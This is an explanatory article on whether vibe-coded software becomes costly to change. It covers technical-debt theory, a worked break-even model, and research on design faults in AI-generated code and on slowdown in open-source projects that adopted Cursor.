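# The maintainability of vibe-coded software: change costs, design quality and the role of experienced engineers

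## What vibe coding is and why software becomes costly to change

Vibe coding is the practice of directing an AI model in plain language and accepting the code it writes without reading it closely. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI and once led AI work at Tesla, coined the term in a post on X in February 2025. *Vibe Coding*, by the software engineer Martin Fowler (2026), reprints the post in full. Karpathy described talking to a code editor with a built-in large language model. He accepted every change it proposed, pasted error messages back without comment, and asked for random changes when a bug persisted, aiming to "forget that the code even exists". He wrote that the code grew beyond his usual comprehension, which he thought tolerable for "throwaway weekend projects".

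Plenty of software stays in use long after it is written, and somebody has to change it when users ask for new features, laws change or faults turn up. The change cost is the time or money that one further change takes. Maintainability is the more general property of how easily people can understand, correct and extend the software. Vibe coding clearly reduces the time and money needed to produce a first version. People disagree about whether it raises the cost of later changes, partly because they mean different things by "vibe coding".

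Within weeks of Karpathy's post, many people were using "vibe coding" to mean any programming with AI help. The programmer Simon Willison objected to this in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025). He argued that a developer who has reviewed the model's code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to a colleague is doing ordinary software development, even though a model wrote it. For serious work, his rule was never to commit code (add it to the project's recorded history of changes) unless he could explain exactly what it did. Fowler makes the same distinction and calls the reviewed kind "agentic programming". A plainer name is "AI-assisted code", meaning code from an AI model that a developer has read or edited.

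This distinction has since become harder to maintain. In May 2026, Willison (2026) admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that he no longer reviewed every line his coding agents wrote, even for production software. (A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands on its own to complete a programming task.) He compared this with using another team's image-resizing service, whose code he would read only if something went wrong. The comparison made him uneasy because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose, and because each time unreviewed code works, he becomes more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment. He also noticed that in half an hour he could now produce a project with a hundred commits, good documentation and thorough tests that looked the same as one made with great care. This complicates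 research, because a project's history may show that an agent took part but seldom shows how closely anyone read the code.

AI-written code in general is now common. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. (A pull request is a proposed change that a developer or agent submits for review before the project merges it.) These figures come from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which puts the September count at 110 million, about six times March's. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Industry-wide figures come only from surveys. *AI-Generated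 Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports an AI-generated share of 47% from a survey of over 15,000 professional developers that the toolmaker JetBrains ran between May and July.

None of these numbers measures vibe coding. A pull request exists so that someone can review the change, and Google's engineers approve what the AI writes. The statistics don't show how much actual review takes place.

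### How one change becomes five

Suppose the codebase of a small online shop (all the source files that make up the program) calculates sales tax in five places: the basket page, the checkout, the invoice, the refund form and the monthly report to the tax office. Whoever built the shop wrote a line for the basket that multiplies a price by 0.20, then copied it whenever a new feature needed it. The code works, but when the government raises the rate to 21%, someone has to change five lines instead of one.

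Somebody has to find all five copies. Searching the files for "0.20" helps, but it misses any copy that divides the price by 5 or multiplies it by 1.20 to get the total with tax. It also turns up a 20% discount for students, which must not change. If nobody updates the refund form, customers who paid tax at 21% get it back at 20%. This is a regression, a fault that a later change introduces in something that used to work.

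Programmers guard against regressions with tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the code and checks the result, for example, that the tax on 100 euros is 21 euros. But a test of the checkout doesn't check the refund form, so a shop with five copies of the tax rule needs five tests. A programmer who forgot one of the copies has probably forgotten its test too.

The shop's problem so far is duplication, where the same logic appears in more than one place. Duplication is a hidden form of coupling, the degree to which a change in one part of a program forces changes in others. The five lines have to change together, although none of them refers to the others. Coupling can also come from a direct connection. Suppose the refund form finds the tax by reading the fourth line of the printed invoice. A designer who adds a line above it for the delivery address will break refunds without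 touching the refund code. Programmers call a program with many such connections entangled, and finding out what else a change will affect takes more work than typing the change.

Exceptions make duplicated code even harder to change. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. The original tax line has one path. If books become exempt, the code needs a branch to check for them and has two paths. Another branch for customers abroad makes three. That means three cases to understand and test if the code is in one place, but fifteen if there are five copies, and the copies may end up defining a book differently. Cyclomatic complexity gives a rough idea of how much a person or an agent has to keep in mind while making a change. A high number does not prove bad work, since some tax law is complicated.

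A copied rule is a standard example of a code smell, a pattern that tends to make code harder to maintain, even though it is not an error. Static analysis tools, which check code without running it, can count many kinds of smell, so researchers use them to compare large numbers of projects. But the tools can also flag code that does not need fixing. The student discount and the old tax rule both multiplied a price by 0.20, so a tool that looks for repeated lines would flag them as duplicates. Merging them would be a mistake, because they were equal by coincidence and will change for different reasons.

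Programmers fix this duplication by refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. Here, a programmer would move the tax rule into a single function that the basket, checkout, invoice, refund form and report all call. This might take an afternoon and customers would notice no difference, but the next change of tax rate would mean editing only one line. A coding agent can do the refactoring in minutes, but a vibe coder who never opens the files will rarely see a reason to ask for it, and will not know whether the agent, unprompted, merged the five copies or added a sixth.

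### Debt, ageing and lost understanding

Programmers use the term technical debt for saving time now by writing code that will be harder to change later. The term goes back to Ward Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on software for managing cash investments. His small team developed the product from a working prototype and rewrote its mature parts many times. Cunningham compared shipping code in its first form to going into debt. A little debt sped up development, provided the team promptly repaid it by rewriting the code. The interest was the time programmers spent working with code that was not quite right, and he warned that debt left unpaid could bring an entire engineering organisation to a standstill.

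Cunningham defended debt as much as he warned against it. He likened the alternative, working a program out in full before writing any of it, to paying everything up front, and he thought this a poor choice in a market that changed quickly. In his account, indebted code could work well and satisfy the customer completely, so debt did not mean faulty code. People tend to leave out both points when they repeat his account. As *Managing Technical Debt* notes, the term has since spread well beyond first versions. It now covers any shortcut in design or code that saves effort today and raises the cost of later changes.

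The metaphor also doesn't explain how a shortcut raises costs. The computer scientist David Parnas offered an explanation in *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1971), which set out the rule that programmers now call information hiding. Under this rule, each decision that is likely to change gets its own part of the program, called a module, so that the rest of the program does not depend on what was decided. In the shop, how to compute tax is such a decision.

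Few programmers instinctively divide their work this way. In his 1994 lecture *Software Aging*, Parnas observed that they think in processing steps, such as taking the order, totalling it, printing the invoice and filing the report. Each step needs the tax, so each gets its own copy of the tax rule. Even competent programmers do this, because it follows the natural order of the work. Parnas found that in practice programmers rarely hid design decisions well, although textbooks had recommended the method for years, and he partly blamed deadlines. He also conceded that nobody can make everything equally easy to change, so designers have to guess which changes will come, and some guesses will be wrong.

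The lecture was mainly about how programs age. A program ages when its owners leave it unchanged while users come to expect more. It also ages when people who do not understand the original design make changes to it, which Parnas called "ignorant surgery". After one such change, a maintainer has to know both the design and the exception to it. After many, the original designers no longer understand the program, and the people who made the changes never did. The program also grows, because adding new code is easier than adapting old code that nobody fully understands, and a change that once touched one or two places now touches many. Parnas reported that early observers had documented systems in which each repaired error introduced, on average, more than one new error.

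Parnas's remedies were to design for change, document precisely, and have someone responsible for the product's long-term future review each design well before any code existed. Vibe coding skips the review and usually the separate design. An agent has an advantage over the hurried maintainers Parnas described because it can read much of the codebase before each change. This may protect the design, but only if the agent can recover the design from the code.

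In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up while they do it. He called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do the thing and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of code corresponds to and why the piece is as it is. When a new demand comes up, the programmer can also see which existing part of the program it most resembles, and so where the change belongs.

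His main example was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, the extensions it proposed ignored facilities that were built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation, and added patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. Members of group A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

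Naur therefore described programs as alive or dead. A program is alive while a team that holds its theory controls the changes to it, and it dies when that team breaks up. A dead program may go on running and giving useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a modification that nobody can make intelligently. Naur thought it strictly impossible to rebuild the theory from documentation alone. He advised a new team to discard a dead program and solve the problem from scratch, which he said would cost no more than reviving the old program and might cost less.

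On these definitions, a vibe-coded program is dead from the start, because no person ever held its theory. Suppose that the shop's refund form rounds the tax down while the checkout rounds it to the nearest cent, because the tax office once insisted on it. An agent that merges the five copies of the rule will remove the difference, and the tests may well pass. Only the person who dealt with the tax office knew the reason for the difference, and if the owner of a vibe-coded shop accepted the odd rounding without reading the code, nobody knew it.

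Naur's evidence was thin. It consisted of the compiler case, a second case about fault-finding in an industrial monitoring system of some 200,000 lines, and his own experience. Group B did eventually get its compiler. Naur also tied theories to human beings because he thought no set of rules can capture a judgement of similarity. That argument applies more clearly to written documents than to language models, which, like people, do not work from a list of written rules. An agent starting a fresh session is in something like group B's position without group A to ask, so it has to work out the intentions from the text. How well current agents do this is an empirical question, and so is how much developers understand of the code that AI writes for them, which researchers have begun to test. Naur's advice to start again is somewhat more persuasive now, because rewriting a program costs far less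 than it did in 1985.

### A break-even model

Cunningham's interest, Parnas's spreading changes and Naur's lost theory all predict that change cost rises as a program grows. They do not give a rate, and the rate decides whether a fast start is worth having. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A team adds features of equal size, one after another. By hand, the first feature costs 10 hours and each later one costs 1% more than the one before. With AI, the first costs 5 hours and each later one 3% more. The hours for feature number *n* are then

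$$\text{by hand: } 10 \times 1.01^{\,n-1} \qquad\qquad \text{with AI: } 5 \times 1.03^{\,n-1}$$

The first feature costs half as much with AI as by hand. With each further feature, the ratio of AI cost to hand cost rises by a factor of 1.03/1.01, or just under 2%. It takes 36 such increases for the ratio to double, so the 37th feature is the first that costs more with AI.

| Feature | By hand, this feature (hours) | With AI, this feature (hours) | By hand, total so far (hours) | With AI, total so far (hours) |
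|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10.0 | 5.0 | 10 | 5 |
| 20th | 12.1 | 8.8 | 220 | 134 |
| 37th | 14.3 | 14.5 | 445 | 331 |
| 61st | 18.2 | 29.5 | 835 | 845 |
| 100th | 26.8 | 93.3 | 1,705 | 3,036 |

Just before the 37th feature, the AI route is about 114 hours ahead. That lead then shrinks until the 61st feature, when the AI route's total hours overtake the other route's. A project that ends before then takes less time with AI. An owner who abandons the program after 30 features has spent 238 hours instead of 348, and would have gained nothing from better code. Karpathy's weekend projects and most prototypes also end early enough to benefit.

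The model also shows how easily a team could misjudge its position. At the 20th feature, AI is still clearly cheaper, both for that feature and in total, though the cost of a feature has already risen by three quarters. In *Technical Debt*, Fowler says he thinks neglecting design speeds delivery only up to a "design payoff line", which teams reach in weeks rather than months. He calls the underlying idea a hypothesis, and it concerns poor design in general, not AI-generated code specifically.

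Whether the AI route ends up costing more depends on the gap between the two growth rates. If hand-written and AI-written programs became more expensive to change at the same rate, whether 1%, 3% or 10% per feature, the AI route would always cost half as much. Hand-built programs also become slower to change, so the evidence has to compare the two. Researchers who followed 807 open-source projects as they adopted the AI code editor Cursor measured a slowdown after an early gain in speed, though with tools that are now well out of date.

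Better tools delay the point at which the AI route becomes more expensive. Suppose that after the 30th feature a new model halves the cost of every later change on the AI route. AI then stays cheaper per feature until the 72nd feature instead of the 37th, and cheaper in total until about the 104th. The relative cost of the AI route doubles about every 35 features, so if tools halved the cost of changes at least that often, the AI route would never become more expensive. A team that finishes one feature a week would need a halving every eight months. A team that finishes one a day would need a halving every few weeks, so building faster with AI leaves less time for the tools to improve.

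This last calculation assumes that a better model cuts the cost of changing a badly entangled program by the same proportion as for a tidy one. The reduction could be larger for the entangled program, if the new model is good at sorting out the kind of confusion an older one left behind, or it could be smaller. Fowler allows that more capable models may cope with even the worst-structured software, but up to May 2026 he had observed that good structure makes the work easier for models too.

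## Programs generated from scratch and the design faults found in them

In *Beyond Functional Correctness* (April 2026), Kashif, Li and colleagues used the AI code editor Cursor to generate ten whole programs, then inspected the code to see how well it was designed. The programs included a CV builder, an online shop, a social network for phones and a till system.

The researchers first piloted unplanned prompting, which they equate with vibe coding, but it failed. Short project descriptions produced programs of under 1,000 lines with few faults worth reporting. Longer descriptions produced larger programs, but these stopped running or developed serious logical errors as they grew. The researchers therefore followed a fixed procedure for the final ten programs. Cursor turned each description into a requirements file and a list of features, and Kashif corrected both. Cursor then built one feature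 at a time, server code before screens. Kashif, who wrote none of the code, tried out each feature and replied with error messages or screenshots until it worked.

The procedure does not include reading the code before accepting it. It is closer to vibe coding with a plan and regular testing than to AI-assisted coding, although Kashif and colleagues contrast it with vibe coding.

The projects average 16,965 lines and 114 files, and the largest has 28,505 lines. Two of the researchers tested every requirement by hand and found that 91% worked on average. Sixteen requirements failed because Cursor had left out eleven and made logical errors in the other five. Users of the social network, for example, could not edit their posts. The researchers tested against requirements that Cursor had drafted and Kashif had corrected, so they would not have counted a need as missing if both Cursor and Kashif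 had overlooked it.

To inspect the design, they ran two static analysis tools. CodeScene, which looks mainly at functions and files, reported 1,305 faults. SonarQube, which also checks single statements, reported 4,805. The researchers dismissed 1,612 of these as false alarms, such as complaints about a naming style that WordPress recommends, and kept 3,193. These were CodeScene's six most common kinds of fault:

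| Fault | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated code | 383 | Six largely repetitive functions in a vocabulary app's quiz generator |
| Functions with many paths | 377 | A chart tool's upload function, with a cyclomatic complexity of 36 |
| Very long functions | 171 | The till system's 206-line search for applicable discounts |
| Conditions that combine many checks | 112 | Six checks joined by "and" in the CV builder |
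| Functions with several blocks of nested conditions | 79 | The social network's function for reacting to a post |
| Files with many branches overall | 76 | A 1,693-line file in the CV builder that handles requests and also contains the page designs |

SonarQube's larger total of 3,193 faults is a weaker indicator of maintainability, because 1,900 of them concern the conventions of a particular technology. Of those, 128 are only recommendations to use a newer name for the browser's global object. The more serious groups include 397 cases of dead, duplicate or redundant code, 333 of poor error handling and 273 of excessive complexity. The two tools agreed on only 133 faults, most of them about complexity, and SonarQube rated all of these critical.

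CodeScene found an average of one fault per 130 lines. It is unclear whether that is a high rate, because the study has no human-written projects built from the same descriptions for comparison. The researchers counted features that should make changes harder, but they did not measure the cost of any change because nobody extended the ten projects. They also acknowledge that tools like CodeScene can miss coupling between modules, which may matter more than anything in the table. They let Cursor choose the model automatically and do not name the models it used, so the counts cannot show how a current model would do.

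### A change to the quiz generator

The vocabulary app offers easy, medium and hard quizzes for people learning Chinese. Cursor wrote two functions for each difficulty, one to build the quiz and one to make up the answer options. Kashif and colleagues counted about 150 duplicated lines in these six functions and only 30 unique ones. Each quiz-building function fetches all the words at the learner's level and stops with an error if there are too few for a quiz. It then shuffles the words, takes as many as it needs, and passes the full list to the function that makes up the options.

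Suppose the owner now wants quizzes to skip words that a learner has mastered. The new filter has to come before the check for too few words. If it comes after, the check will pass for a learner who has mastered nearly every word, and the program will crash because too few words remain for the quiz. The programmer also has to decide whether mastered words may still appear as wrong answers, because removing them from the full list could leave too few options.

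The programmer must make and test the same change in each of the three quiz functions. If they put the filter in the wrong place only in the hard quiz, the easy and medium quizzes will still work, and the fault may go unnoticed for months. Refactoring would leave one function for quizzes and one for options, with the difficulty as a setting.

This is a fairly mild case because the copies sit in one file under similar names. An agent that opens the file will probably see them all and may update them correctly within a minute. Copies in separate files are easier to miss.

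### How the code becomes entangled

In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe what happened with copies in separate files, drawing on their own experience of building prototypes with Cursor and similar tools. The article does not name the models they used. It also gives no failure rates, so it shows that certain problems occur but not how often.

In one prototype, the AI assistant regenerated a server component and created a second copy of `database.py` with slightly different function names. The program used only one copy. When the assistant later regenerated related code, the new code called functions from the unused copy, and the program failed without reporting an error. Someone had to read several regenerated files to find the cause. In another case, the team found three unused modules and duplicate utility files whose functions overlapped but had different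 names. In a third, the assistant regenerated one service and changed how it checked logins, after which the services that depended on it rejected users.

The reasons for such decisions were also hard to recover. Naur's group B had the original designers' documents, but Waseem and colleagues report that AI-generated software often can't be traced to the prompts and model versions that produced it. Small updates could then overwrite earlier settings or bring back old errors.

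The process behind these cases begins with what the agent can see, which in a fresh session is only the code it reads and any context file. A context file contains developers' instructions, which the agent loads at the start. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked such files in 3,346 open-source projects. Only about 2% of the file locations in the context files were wrong. But of the 184 rules about which parts of the code could depend on which others, the code already broke 33 on the day developers wrote them. Where the code breaks a rule, the agent's instructions describe a different design from the code it reads.

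Agents also read less of the existing code as they add to it. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in September 2026 by giving four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, 75 series of five requests on established Python libraries. Each request started a new session on the code as the agent had left it. A reference solution for each request showed which existing functions a programmer could build on. The agents looked at 83.6% of the relevant library functions for the first request and only 35.4% for the fifth.

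With this partial view, the agent solves the immediate request. In *The Modular Imperative* (October 2025), Kravchuk-Kirilyuk, Graciolli and Amin describe asking a model to add statistics to a to-do app of about 100 lines, in which each module had one job. The model put the statistics in the module that stored the to-do items and edited several other files. In one of two runs, it also changed how other code had to call the function for adding an item, which broke existing code.

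When the researchers asked for a separate statistics module, the model created one. But in one of the two runs, the new module read the storage module's private data directly instead of using its public functions. The program looks modular in a list of files, but changing how the storage module keeps its data could break the statistics.

These were tiny tests with a model from 2025, and better instructions helped. For another request, adding "Respect modularity" and "Only implement what is explicitly requested" was enough to get a clean change to a single file. Modular code was not always easier for the model to change. The model generated a mock blog dashboard twice, once as a single file and once as separate modules, and then converted both to the React framework. The single file converted cleanly, but converting the modular version introduced several bugs, one of which took five further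 prompts to fix. The researchers suggest that the modular structure may not have matched the structure expected in React.

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports three trials in which a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a list of features but no guidance on architecture. It also kept to the request, building a complete, working system in which all the parts shared one data store. The overall quality score was 5.08, compared with 8.42 when the model received guidance. Part of that gap arose because the score rewarded adherence to an architecture that the model had not been given. The gap in code quality alone was smaller, with scores of 7.33 without guidance and 9.00 with it.

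An agent that solves a request without considering the rest of the program often writes code that already exists. Ma and colleagues found that failing to see the original explains only part of this duplication. The agents opened nearly all of the functions they had written for earlier requests, and each new request listed those functions and encouraged the agents to reuse them. Even so, the share they reused fell from 83.9% at the second request to 69.1% at the fifth.

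As a result, duplicates accumulated. The researchers counted a function as duplicated if the new code called at least 80% of the functions it relied on but not the function itself. The share of series containing a duplicate rose from 13.8% after the first request to 50.8% after the fifth. The share of tests that passed barely changed, so a vibe coder who judged the program by whether it worked would not have noticed the duplicates. With DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, between a quarter and a third of the series ended with a duplicate, compared with half or more for the other three models.

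Reuse also depended on what the request included. When Ma and colleagues left out the list of earlier functions in a further test with one model, Qwen3.7-plus, reuse of those functions fell from 67.8% to 30.0%, and 89.3% of the series ended with a duplicate. Replacing the list with the full source code of the model's earlier work did not help, though that version of the request also lacked the encouragement to reuse it. A vibe coder who types "add a refund page" supplies neither the list nor the encouragement, so the worst of these results may be the most relevant. However, the benchmark penalises even reasonable solutions if they do not call the same functions as the reference, and no human programmers attempted the tasks.

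Each prompt builds on the code left by the last one. Once there are two versions of a function, an agent in a new session may find both, with no record of which one the program uses, as happened with `database.py`. The agent also has more to read as the codebase grows. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), code became more complex and repetitive in most runs as agents kept extending their own programs.

Attempts at repair can make this worse. Waseem and colleagues were building a code analysis tool when its results stopped displaying correctly. They asked the assistant several times to fix the display. It rewrote how the program tracked its data and added new server functions, error handlers and debugging panels. Each attempt added hundreds of lines without fixing the fault. When the team read the code themselves, they found a simple mismatch between the server's interface and the one the page was written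 to use.

Many owners of vibe-coded software could not have done that. In *Artifical Debt*, the programmer Brent Roose (2026) describes a call from his cousin, who had vibe-coded an app for his local basketball club a year earlier. The app had stopped working two days before an important game. The cousin could not read the code or fix it himself, and his prompts had not worked either. Roose declined to debug unfamiliar code at such short notice and could only suggest trying another agent. He does not say what was wrong with the app or whether bad design contributed.

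### Smaller programs and a comparison with students

Small generated programs can look much tidier than Kashif and colleagues' projects. In *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*, Marceca, Rossi and Mariani (2026) had Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Windsurf generate 48 small web apps between April 2025 and January 2026, mostly with Claude Sonnet 3.5. SonarQube found no duplication in the server code and an average of 3.6 to 4.9 maintainability issues per app, depending on the coding tool. It found between 53 and 584 issues in each of Kashif and colleagues' projects, although that count also included user-interface code and other kinds of fault.

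Program size probably explains some of the difference. The most complex of Marceca and colleagues' apps, a system for running queued tasks, had between 6.7 and 13.7 maintainability issues on average, while the simple note manager had between 1.3 and 3. The way they built the apps may also matter. Each tool generated a whole app from one prompt and then needed fewer than two rounds of corrections on average. Nobody added features afterwards, so there was little chance for new code to build on earlier shortcuts. These results fit the idea that entanglement builds up as a program grows, but the study did not test it and had no human-written apps for comparison.

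*Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) compared AI-generated programs with students' versions of Kalah, a board game in which players move seeds between small pits (houses) and collect them in larger ones (stores). Postgraduate students on a software maintenance course had written the game in Java, 93 in 2021, before AI coding assistants were common, and 57 in 2024. The researchers had GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models generate it about 90 times each, with detailed design advice in the prompt. They kept only programs that passed all 19 tests.

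The AI-generated programs were smaller than the students', with less total coupling and generally fewer code smells per thousand lines, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's had more. They also concentrated the work in fewer classes (a class groups the data and functions for one kind of thing). Of the 2021 students, 78% gave houses their own class, while the Gemini models did so in 12% to 19% of their programs and GPT-5.4 never did. Most of the students' programs would therefore have an obvious place to add special rules for certain houses in the game, but in GPT-5.4's programs those rules would have to go into a class that also did other work.

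Zhang and colleagues call this oversimplification. That is partly a matter of judgement, since a game this small may not need a separate class for each kind of pit, and the simpler version may take less work to maintain if nobody ever asks for special houses. The students were also not experienced engineers, and those in 2024 may have used AI, as their programs fell between the 2021 students' and the models' on many measures. But most of the AI-generated programs would have looked better on a count of code smells, which would not have revealed the missing classes, so Kashif and colleagues' totals are a poor guide to design as a whole.

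More capable models may not solve the problem on their own. Ghimire and Damian cite a 2026 study by Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby in which more capable models tended to write more bloated and more heavily coupled code, even with detailed prompts. They also cite Larsen and Moghaddam, who found no change in the number of architectural smells after Java projects adopted coding agents. Those projects already had a structure, which may have given the agents a sound design to follow.

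## Cursor in 806 open-source projects: speed, complexity and later slowdown

Design faults matter to an owner mainly if they slow later work. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) looked for such a slowdown in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 (an earlier version of the article counted 807). They followed the projects until August 2025. The median project had three contributors and 209 commits, and TypeScript was the main language in almost half of the projects.

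The data don't show how closely the developers read the code Cursor wrote, so the projects probably contain a mixture of vibe-coded and AI-assisted code. The data also don't show which of the several models available in Cursor the developers used. Cursor itself changed during the study, adding an agent in November 2024 and making it the default in February 2025.

### How the comparison worked

Cursor users can save standing instructions for the AI in a file called `.cursorrules` or a folder called `.cursor`. He et al. searched GitHub for these and used the date of the first commit that added or changed one as the adoption date. They found 3,306 projects and kept those with at least ten stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark) to exclude coursework, toy projects and spam.

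Comparing these projects only before and after adoption would have shown little about Cursor's effect. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) gives such a comparison for ten projects that adopted OpenHands, another coding agent. They made 270 commits before adoption and 1,841 afterwards. But these figures are deliberately uncorrected, and some of the projects had barely begun when they adopted the agent, so those would probably have sped up anyway.

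He and colleagues therefore needed similar projects that had not adopted Cursor. For each month of adoption, they sampled up to 10,000 other projects and estimated how likely each was to adopt Cursor, given its age and past activity, especially in the previous six months. They then matched each adopter with three non-adopters that had a similar likelihood and the same main programming language, which gave 1,380 comparison projects. The match was imperfect. At adoption, the adopters averaged 1,076 pull requests and the comparison projects 266, although a few very large projects pull such averages up.

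The method they used, difference-in-differences, allows for unequal starting points by comparing rates of change. Suppose an adopter's complexity score rises from 1,000 to 1,680 while that of its comparison project rises from 800 to 960. The comparison project's score grew by a factor of 1.2, so the adopter would have reached 1,200 if it had grown at the same rate. It actually reached 1,680, which is 40% more, and the method attributes the extra 40% to Cursor:

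$$\frac{1680/1000}{960/800} - 1 = \frac{1.68}{1.20} - 1 = 0.40$$

Anything that speeds up both projects equally, such as a general improvement in programming tools, cancels out. The calculation assumes that the adopter would otherwise have kept pace with its comparison project. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. He and colleagues found no significant divergence from six to two months before adoption.

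In the full analysis, the researchers fitted a statistical model to data from months when projects were not using Cursor. The model accounted for lasting differences between projects, changes that affected every project in a given month, and factors such as lines of code and the number of contributors. They used it to predict how each adopter would have developed without Cursor, then averaged the differences between those predictions and what actually happened.

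### Two fast months, then more complexity

The gain in speed was large but brief. In the conference version of the article, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) estimate that adopters added 281% more lines of code in the first month than they would have without Cursor, and 48% more in the second. Commits were 55% higher in the first month and 14.5% higher in the second. After that, neither measure was significantly above the level expected without Cursor. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by 28.6%, while the 2.6% rise in commits was not statistically significant.

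The changes in the code itself lasted longer. SonarQube's static-analysis warnings rose by 30.3% on average and cognitive complexity by 41.6%, and both were still elevated six months after adoption. Cognitive complexity is SonarQube's estimate of how hard code is to follow. It resembles cyclomatic complexity but gives extra weight to nested branches. The article's discussion section gives the rise in cognitive complexity as 25%, which conflicts with its table of results. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly.

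Most of the new warnings concerned style and maintainability. In a sample that He and colleagues examined without a comparison group, new warnings about naming conventions rose from 12 to 33 per project per month and complexity warnings from 8 to 23, while warnings about logic errors rose only from 7.6 to 9.7. Warnings about outdated functions fell, perhaps because the models had been trained on recent code.

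### Does the extra complexity slow projects down?

To test whether debt slows later work, He and colleagues ran a second analysis relating each month's complexity and warnings to the number of lines added the next month. A simple correlation could mislead, because a burst of work raises complexity and a quiet month may follow for unrelated reasons. They therefore used the part of each month's complexity that they could predict from its values two and three months earlier. This works only if those earlier values are unrelated to anything else that unexpectedly speeds up or slows down the project now.

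They estimated a coefficient of −0.718 for complexity and −0.588 for warnings. Both the causes and the outcome are on logarithmic scales, so doubling complexity multiplies the next month's added lines by

$$2^{-0.718} \approx 0.61$$

which is a fall of about 39%. Doubling the warnings gives a fall of about 33%. The article itself states falls of 64.5% and 50.3%, but these do not follow from its coefficients. By the same formula, the 41.6% rise in complexity that the researchers attributed to Cursor would cut the lines added by about 22%.

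A loss of that size is substantial but does not explain why the early gain vanished. In this analysis, adopting Cursor raised the number of lines added by 184%, so complexity would have to grow to more than four times its original level to cancel the gain. He and colleagues consider such growth unlikely and suspect that many developers were enthusiastic at first, became frustrated and then used Cursor less or gave it up. The gain in speed continued in months when developers were still editing their Cursor instructions.

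The later slowdown brought adopters back, on average, to roughly the speed expected without Cursor. The analysis suggests that they might have been faster with simpler code. Its estimates combine adopters and non-adopters, so they support the old idea that technical debt slows any project but don't show that AI-written debt is worse than other debt.

Lines added are also a poor measure of change cost. A month of refactoring may add few lines and make the next five features quicker to build, while an agent that copies a tax rule into five files adds more lines than one that reuses it. Estimating the growth rates in the break-even model would require data on the hours spent on comparable features, which He and colleagues did not have.

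*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026), a case study of one of its own researchers, concludes that a developer can sustain an agent's speed within a strict set of engineering controls. The study covers only that one person, who also reported obsessive use of the tools and physical strain from long sessions.

### More code, or harder code?

SonarQube's warnings and complexity scores are totals for a whole codebase, so they would rise if Cursor added more code of the same quality. When He and colleagues controlled for the size of the codebase, the lines added that month and the previous month's level of warnings, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings. Adopters seem to have accumulated warnings about as fast as other projects that grew at the same pace. Cursor's effect on complexity shrank to 9% but remained significant, which suggests that the code was somewhat harder to follow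 for its size.

The 9% is closer to a one-month effect, because the model holds the previous month's complexity constant, and this effect could build up over time. The other 33 percentage points therefore did not necessarily come from growth alone. The main comparison also adjusted for lines of code, yet it produced a figure of 41.6%. The article does not explain the difference, and it remains uncertain how much of the rise in complexity comes from the volume of code.

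Even an increase in code volume alone could be good or bad for the owner. Higher totals are to be expected if the extra code gave users new features, but the extra code is technical debt if it did the same work in more lines. He et al. did not count features, so they cannot tell these cases apart.

In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), Larsen and Moghaddam compared 74 Java projects that had adopted agentic tools, mostly Claude Code, with 77 similar projects. They measured code size and counted architectural smells, which are faults in how the parts of a program depend on each other, such as two packages that each need the other. Over six months, the adopters' code grew 12.8% more than the comparison projects' code, but the number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%, well within the margin of error).

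This result is consistent with that of He and colleagues. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that both can be true because an agent can write convoluted functions and still respect the boundaries between modules, but they did not test this explanation. The result counts against the fear that agents quickly entangle any program they work on. However, these were established projects, about six years old on average, and the analysis failed most often on the largest ones because its software ran out of memory.

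Larsen and Moghaddam also argue that He and colleagues' results show a decline in quality per line of code, because warnings rose by 30% and lines of code by only 28.6%. They misread the second figure, which is the rise in lines added each month. If developers add 1,286 lines in a month instead of 1,000 to a codebase of 50,000 lines, the codebase grows by about 2.6% that month, not 28.6%.

### Were the adopters about to grow anyway?

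A team may install Cursor because it is about to start a large piece of work. The matching helps if growth is already visible in the previous six months, but it does not account for work that is only planned. If a start-up receives funding in March, hires two developers, adopts Cursor and begins a rewrite, its earlier activity may look the same as that of a quiet project. Such plans could partly explain the first-month jump in lines added, and also the later complexity, since larger, more ambitious programs are usually more complex.

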